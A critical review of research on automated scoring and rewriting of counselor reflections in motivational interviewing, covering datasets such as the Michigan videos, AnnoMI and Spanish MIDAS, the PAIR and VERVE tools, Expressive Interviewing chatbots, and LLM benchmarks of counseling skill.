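Pérez-Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that some of the conversations don't involve real patients. They defend the videos on the grounds that clinical studies often use simulated patients to improve practitioners' communication skills. They cite a 2014 study by Imel and colleagues that compared therapists' work with simulated and real patients.

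That study gives the defense only partial support. It found an average correlation of 0.4 between how closely therapists followed MI with simulated patients and with real ones, according to *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in 'simulated' and 'real-life' consultations differ* (Bard, Forsberg and colleagues, 2023). Bard and colleagues made a similar comparison with 36 Swedish cattle vets, half of whom had already had MI training. Each vet held three telephone role-plays with an actor and was asked to record five consultations with farmers. The vets scored significantly lower with real clients on empathy, partnership and cultivating change talk.

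However, the vets ranked similarly by skill in both settings. Those who did best in the role-plays also drew more change talk from real farmers than untrained vets did. So role-play seems useful for identifying who is better at MI, but it will tend to overstate everyone's skill.

The vets were trying to do well and only their clients were acting, but in a "bad MI" video the counselor is acting too. Evidence about simulated clients doesn't show whether a counselor who is acting badly on purpose makes mistakes like those of real trainees, which may be much less obvious than scolding a client for drinking. A classifier trained on these videos could still miss the real mistakes. Running it on ordinary trainee sessions that experts had rated separately would test this.

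### The conflict over mirroring

In the videos, good counselors' language was more closely aligned with their clients' language. But Althoff and colleagues had found that more successful counselors mirrored people less. Their data came from 80,885 text-message conversations handled by 408 crisis counselors. After each conversation, the service asked the texter, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" and got an answer about one time in five. Among the 113 counselors with enough rated conversations, the researchers compared the 40 most successful with the 40 least successful.

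The more successful counselors had a style coordination of 0.029 toward texters, compared with 0.032 for the less successful ones. The difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.3 percentage points. Althoff and colleagues interpret it as a sign that successful counselors have more control over the conversation.

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict. People in the videos talk face to face, while texters and counselors write to each other with delays. And motivational interviewing centers on the client, so the counselor's role is more supportive than directive.

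Both explanations are plausible, but neither fits the group's 2017 study of empathy. That study also used spoken MI sessions, yet counselors with low empathy ratings echoed their clients more. If speech or MI explained the result from the videos, the 2017 sessions should have shown it too.

The conflict may come partly from the use of different measures. Good and bad counseling in the videos differed most clearly in style matching, which Althoff and colleagues didn't calculate. A counselor can score high on matching and low on coordination, as the highly rated counselors did in the 2017 paper. That leaves a disagreement only about coordination, for which the 2019 paper reports no significance test.

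The two studies also agree on a behavior closer to reflective listening. In response to nearly identical opening messages, the more successful texting counselors checked their understanding, with phrases such as "that sounds like", in 12.6% of their replies, compared with 4.1% for the less successful. The more successful counselors also repeated less of the texter's wording. For training, the safer lesson is probably that a counselor can show understanding without copying how the other person talks.

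### Spanish counseling

In *Examining Spanish Counseling with MIDAS*, Aylin Gunal, Bowen Yi and colleagues, including Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, collected 74 Spanish-language conversations from YouTube. Two native speakers corrected the transcripts produced by Amazon's transcription service. Three paid counselors with MI experience reached an ICC of 0.92 on five conversations, then marked 884 questions and 415 reflections.

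Gunal and colleagues compared these Spanish conversations with the 72 high-quality English conversations from 2018. The balance of talk varied more during the Spanish conversations, and they took this as a sign that Spanish-speaking counselors talked more than their clients. Spanish-speaking counselors used more words about the future and about inhibition, such as *evitar* ("avoid"), while English-speaking counselors used more words about hearing and perceiving. Spanish-speaking clients used more words of agreement. Gunal and colleagues suggest that these differences may be cultural, because health professionals in many Spanish-speaking countries take a more directive approach.

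Differences in quality could produce the same pattern. The team selected the English conversations for high quality but only assumed the Spanish ones were good, because their makers meant them to show MI skills. The similar average ratio of reflections to questions (0.59 in Spanish and 0.64 in English) supports this assumption somewhat. But in the 2018 English data, inhibition words were typical of bad counseling and hearing words were typical of good counseling. The Spanish set may contain more mediocre counseling, and nobody can distinguish between the two explanations until experts rate its quality.

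The team also trained classifiers to recognize questions and reflections. They started from BERT, a language model that researchers can adapt to a task with labeled examples, and used a version built for each language. They then used a multilingual version to train on one language and test on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, question or reflection | Accuracy, question, reflection or neither | F-score for reflections (three-way task) |
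|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 83% | 88% | 0.46 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 92% | 92% | 0.66 |
| English | Spanish | 77% | 89% | 0.29 |
| Spanish | English | 84% | 89% | 0.22 |

The three-way accuracies are all close to 90%, mostly because "neither" is common and easy to recognize. The reflection scores show how much the software's performance dropped between languages. A training tool for Spanish-speaking counselors would therefore need Spanish examples, at least with models of this type, though the change of model may account for some of the drop.

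Gunal and colleagues also report that models trained on Spanish outperformed those trained on English. Native speakers had corrected the Spanish transcripts, while the English ones came from automatic captions, and the cleaner text could explain much of the gap. The team acknowledges that the videos may be partly scripted.

### AnnoMI and the question of consent

Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, in *ANNO-MI*, also found many transcription errors in the 2019 dataset's captions, along with lines attributed to the wrong speaker. For AnnoMI, their own dataset of 133 conversations, they paid for professional transcripts and recruited ten experienced MI practitioners to label them. The ten agreed well on what counselors were doing, with a kappa of 0.74 (in a version of the measure for more than two coders). Reflections made up 28% of counselors' utterances in the good conversations and 7% in the bad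 ones, in the same direction as the Michigan result.

AnnoMI has the same weakness, because its labels of good and bad come from the videos' own titles and descriptions. *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023) adds a survey of the ten practitioners. Of the six who replied, five at least somewhat agreed that the counselors' lines resembled real MI, and four said the same of the clients' lines. These answers are mildly reassuring, but mostly about good counseling, since it makes up 110 of the 133 conversations.

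The two groups also handled consent differently. The 2018 and 2019 Michigan papers describe the videos as public and don't mention asking anyone's permission to use them. Wu and colleagues asked the owners for explicit consent to analyze and release the conversations, and obtained it from the people on screen where that applied. They found 346 suitable videos and received permission for 119. Bad examples were scarcer, and their owners were less likely to agree, so AnnoMI has only 23 low-quality conversations, compared with 104 in the Michigan set.

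## Tools that score and rewrite counselor replies

Since 2020, the Michigan group has worked on tools that judge a single counselor reply or suggest a better one. Nearly all of these tools deal with reflections. In the same period, the group also built a chatbot that talked directly to stressed people.

### How PAIR scores a reply

*PAIR* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that reads one client statement and one counselor reply and scores the reply from 0 to 1. A complex reflection should score near 1, a simple reflection in the middle, and a reply that doesn't reflect near 0.

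The team started with 318 client statements from a graduate MI course, on subjects such as diabetes, smoking and vaccination. Two MI experts split the statements and wrote two complex reflections, one simple reflection and two non-reflections for each. Experts may struggle to write convincingly bad replies, so the team also paid three Mechanical Turk workers per statement to give advice, as beginners often do. This produced eight replies per statement, or 2,544 in total. Crowd workers wrote 60% of the non-reflections and none of the reflections, so the program may partly have learned to tell crowd workers' writing from experts' writing.

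PAIR starts from RoBERTa, a small language model, in a version that had already read mental health posts on Reddit. It then learns by comparing replies to the same client. Its first loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is:

loss = max(0, μ − (C − S)) + max(0, μ − (S − N)) + max(0, 2μ − (C − N))

C, S and N are the program's current scores for a complex reflection, a simple reflection and a non-reflection. The margin μ is the minimum gap the team wants between neighboring levels. Each term is zero if the actual gap is at least μ and otherwise equals the shortfall.

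The group's later journal article, *Evaluating Language Models for Assessing Counselor Reflections* (by Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues), gives three replies to a client who asks the counselor, "Have you ever tried to get off coke?" and questions whether the counselor has any idea how hard it is.

| Counselor's reply | Expert label | PAIR's score |
|---|---|---|
| "You believe that I may not understand exactly how hard your struggle is." | Complex reflection | 0.82 |
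| "Trying to get off coke has been really hard on you." | Simple reflection | 0.77 |
| Advice to focus on sobriety and find people who live clean | Non-reflection | 0.11 |

Suppose these scores came up during training and μ was 0.3. The simple reflection scores 0.66 higher than the advice and the complex one scores 0.71 higher, so those gaps are wide enough. But the complex reflection scores only 0.05 higher than the simple one, which is 0.25 short of μ. The loss is therefore 0.25, and training would push those two scores apart.

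In early tests the program tended to ignore the client and reward any reply that sounded reflective. The team added a second loss to prevent this:

mismatch loss = max(0, 2μ − (C − C′)) + max(0, μ − (S − S′))

C′ and S′ are the scores of a complex and a simple reflection that the team took from replies to a different client and paired with this client. A reflection about someone else's drinking should now score well below one that fits. The final version of PAIR minimizes the sum of the two losses.

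### How well it ranks replies

The team tested PAIR on a fifth of the data. The journal article adds three general-purpose language models, which received definitions and a few examples but no training on the task. In the table, Kendall's tau measures how closely a model's ranking matches the expert labels; 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Ranked a complex reflection first | Kendall's tau | Kendall's tau with mismatched replies added |
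|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR without the mismatch loss | 93% | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| PAIR, final version | 64% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary regression, also trained on mismatches | 59% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 33% | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | −0.42 | −0.28 |

Training PAIR to detect mismatched replies made it worse at ranking replies that do fit. Min and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and it may be worth making for a classroom tool, since a student could otherwise earn a high score with a stock phrase. Most of the benefit probably comes from the mismatched examples rather than the special ranking loss, because an ordinary regression model also trained on mismatched replies did almost as well.

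Both papers report exactly the same figures in the first column before and after adding the mismatched replies, and explain this by saying that every model could still find the best reply. That is hard to believe of a version that tends to ignore the client, because it should often have ranked a borrowed complex reflection first.

PAIR beat all three general-purpose models, but it had been trained on replies by the same writers. The general-purpose models also had to choose one of three labels, which produces ties and makes a full ranking harder. In the cocaine example, GPT-3.5 got all three labels right, while PAIR gave the simple reflection a score in its own range for complex reflections. All three general-purpose models are now several generations old, so the comparison can't show whether a small specialized model would still win. Min and colleagues also chose PAIR because it ran on the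 university's own server, kept students' writing there and took less than a second to score about 30 replies. Those reasons still apply when the alternative is a service that sends data to an outside company.

### The classroom trial

In early 2022, 30 students in a graduate MI course used PAIR for three assignments over four weeks. Each assignment had about 20 client statements. After writing their replies, students saw a score for each one and two expert reflections for comparison. They rated the system favorably on average, and some said the practice built their confidence. Most complaints were about saving and loading work.

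An instructor then labeled 2,999 of the students' replies, and PAIR's ratings matched 90.7% of the labels. Always guessing "complex" would have matched 84.6%, because the instructor labeled most of the replies complex reflections. Nobody else labeled them, so we can't tell whether the students really wrote that many complex reflections or the instructor was too generous.

The instructor agreed with 99% of the scores PAIR gave to replies it rated as complex. Of the 531 replies PAIR rated as simple, the instructor called 183 complex, so about a third of those scores were too low. MI experts told the team that scores that are too low do more harm than scores that are too high. The journal article says this is because such errors reinforce poor replies, but that reason better fits scores that are too high.

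Min and colleagues also tried to fool PAIR. Adding a reflective opening such as "it sounds like" to a poor reply fooled it in only 3% of tests, though typos and punctuation changes affected the score in 16%. These results are encouraging for using PAIR to score text that people write.

The trial measured PAIR's accuracy and the students' opinions of it, but not whether their counseling improved. The records might contain some evidence of improvement, because some students may have submitted several versions of a reply. Thirty students answering 60 statements once each would produce about 1,800 replies, far fewer than the 2,999 recorded. But neither paper compares earlier replies with later ones. Even if the replies did improve, the trial had no comparison group to show whether the score or the expert reflections the students also read caused the improvement.

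### Writing and rewriting reflections

Trainees can't tell from a score what to change. The group first tried having a program write a reflection from scratch, in papers led by Siqi Shen in 2020 and 2022. *Generation, Distillation and Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing-Style Reflections* (2024), a paper on a similar system, summarizes the two studies. The 2020 program was GPT-2, an early language model, trained on counseling dialogue and given replies from similar sessions as a guide. The 2022 version added common-sense and medical knowledge. Human reviewers still rated counselors' real reflections as more coherent and accurate, and preferred them overall.

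In *VERVE*, Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2023) tried to keep part of what the trainee had written. In their example, a client is struggling to lose weight and the trainee replies, "Are you sure you've given up all unhealthy food?" VERVE rewrites this as a statement that the client has given up all unhealthy foods and is sure that dieting doesn't work for them.

The program works in three steps:

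1. A classifier that can tell the three levels of reflection apart reads the reply. VERVE blanks out the words that receive at least average attention from the classifier, on the theory that these words make the reply unreflective.
2. A second model, trained only on reflections, reads the client's statement and fills in the blanks.
3. PAIR scores the result. If the score is low, VERVE blanks out more words and tries again.

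If the program only fills in blanks, it can stay too close to the trainee's phrasing. For instance, if "do you" remains in the template, the rewrite will probably be another question. The team therefore also trained the second model on paraphrases, so that it would learn to depart from the template.

On the PAIR dataset, VERVE raised the average reflection score by 0.80 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.45 for the better of two older rewriting methods. But those scores came from the PAIR scoring model, which VERVE had also used to decide when to stop rewriting, so the result partly shows that VERVE can produce replies that PAIR scores highly. Min and colleagues admit that PAIR often gave high scores to incoherent or factually wrong replies, so they also asked people to judge the rewrites.

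Four graduate students without counseling training compared 50 rewrites from each method. They preferred VERVE, which used a small model in 2023, to the better of the older methods 62% of the time for empathy and 56.5% for coherence, though the coherence result could be due to chance. Two professional MI coaches compared VERVE's reflections with ones by human experts. They preferred the human version in 54% of comparisons and VERVE's in 37%, with the rest tied.

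However, the coaches didn't see the trainee's original reply, so they could judge whether the rewrite was a good reflection but not whether it kept the trainee's idea. Keeping that idea is the main reason to rewrite a reply instead of showing a model answer. On the PAIR data, VERVE's rewrites kept only 44% of the original key phrases. A basic version kept 74%, but it changed less and improved the score by only 0.17. The team had planned but not yet run a pilot with students.

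### Expressive Interviewing

*Expressive Interviewing* (Welch, Lahnala and colleagues, 2020) describes the group's pandemic writing program, a chatbot that asked four main questions about the user's biggest problems, something to look forward to, advice for others and something to be grateful for. The chatbot searched each answer for words about topics such as work or health and emotions such as anxiety. If one category clearly dominated, it asked a prepared follow-up question about that category. Otherwise, it asked a general one, such as how the answer related to the user's values.

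The team analyzed 174 sessions, in which users rated their stress from 1 to 7 before and after. The published averages imply that stress fell from about 3.6 to 3.2, but there was no control group. Users who found the session more meaningful tended to report a larger fall. Follow-up questions on a specific topic or emotion were more common among people whose stress fell. This could mean that specific questions help, or that people who write more openly both get more specific questions and benefit more from writing.

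The team also asked 12 people to try both Expressive Interviewing and Woebot, a popular mental health chatbot. The share with high stress fell from 91% to 64% after Expressive Interviewing and to 73% after Woebot. The published percentages all fit a group of 11, which would make the difference between the two programs one person. The programs differed much more in usefulness for discussing COVID (73% for Expressive Interviewing and 18% for Woebot), but Welch and colleagues point out that Woebot was not made for that purpose. Welch, Lahnala and colleagues (2025), in *ISCA*, turned Expressive Interviewing into a general tool for research interviews. They repeated the 91% and 64% figures after describing a study of 174 participants, without mentioning the much smaller comparison that produced them.

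Stewart, Welch and colleagues (2023) ran a stronger test in *Expressive Interviewing Agents to Support Health-Related Behavior Change*. They randomly assigned paid online volunteers to use the program or only answer surveys, and 151 completed the study. Among the program's users, average stress fell from 3.4 to 2.6 immediately afterward. The control group never answered the question about stress, so the study can't show how much of the fall came from the program.

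Both groups answered the same questions about mental health, social life and COVID twice, two weeks apart, and the changes in their answers did not differ significantly on any question. Stewart and colleagues report a significant difference in social activity, but that test combines both surveys, so the groups could have differed from the start. The test of whether social activity changed differently in the two groups was not significant (P = 0.84). More people finished the study in the program group (88 of 100) than in the control group (63 of 100). Stewart and colleagues conclude that the program may offer short-term relief but had no lasting benefit for mental health.

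The group has tested a scoring tool with real trainees and a chatbot with real users, but none of its studies appears to have tested whether automated feedback makes trainees better counselors or helps their clients do better. Assuming either would be risky. Jha and colleagues cite research in which clinicians' MI skills varied widely and fluctuated over two and a half years despite ongoing human supervision. A fair test would give half of a class PAIR's scores and the other half only the expert examples, then have independent coders rate everyone's sessions with new clients.

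### What newer models reveal about reflection scores

Many people now use general-purpose chatbots for mental health support, as *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* notes. This makes it important to evaluate AI counselors as well as train human ones. Language models are very good at earning high scores for reflection.

In the benchmark by Jha and colleagues, the three best language models wrote replies for 34 recorded sessions with addiction patients. Between 96% and 99% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% for the psychiatrist who had held the sessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 sessions and the psychiatrist in seven. But the psychiatrist had talked to live patients, while the models wrote one reply at a time to a fixed transcript, so nobody knows how the patients would have reacted to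 a counselor who used 27 to 46 words per turn instead of seven.

Jha and colleagues warn that the models' advantage may come partly from the measure. MITI gives no credit for "Yeah," even when it is the most natural reply. PAIR has the same weakness because it scores replies as if every client statement called for a reflection. A trainee who tried to maximize PAIR's score in a real session might start to talk like these models.

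Scores for reflection can also miss other skills. In 96 practice conversations, a psychiatrist with unlimited time affirmed clients, sought collaboration and supported clients' autonomy more than any of the ten models tested. (The psychiatrist was also one of the two coders and may have recognized some of the replies, although the names were hidden.) Jha and colleagues consider these behaviors the most strongly related to change talk, but neither PAIR nor VERVE checks for them.

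A clearer warning comes from the study of simulated clients, in which researchers told one AI counselor to be confrontational and persuasive. Between 65% and 68% of its reflections were still complex, above MITI's 50% threshold for good practice, but it averaged between 1.1 and 2.2 out of 5 on the overall MITI ratings. A tool that checked only whether reflections were complex would have given this counselor a good score.

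The results also depended on how the client was simulated. Ordinary simulated clients, which were given their whole life story from the start, committed to change in 89% of conversations with the confrontational counselor. Clients that revealed their motives only when asked appropriately never committed to change with that counselor. A trainee who practiced with the more agreeable clients could come to believe that confrontation works. But the same language model played every counselor and client, and the study has no data on real patients' outcomes.

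*PAIR-SAFE* has one AI check another's replies before they reach the user, using the full set of MITI ratings. If a reply falls short, the checker sends it back with an explanation for revision. Despite its name, the system is not a Michigan project. In simulated conversations, the checked chatbot sought collaboration more often and scored higher on partnership than the unchecked one. This broader feedback might suit trainees better than a single reflection score.

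The checker's standard for an acceptable reply is low, though. The researchers set each threshold halfway between the average ratings of the good and bad videos in the 2019 Michigan dataset. For the combined score on partnership and empathy, those averages were 3.65 and 2.09, so the threshold is 2.87. Including the deliberately bad videos lowers the threshold, so the checker can approve replies that score below 3.5, MITI's threshold for fair practice.
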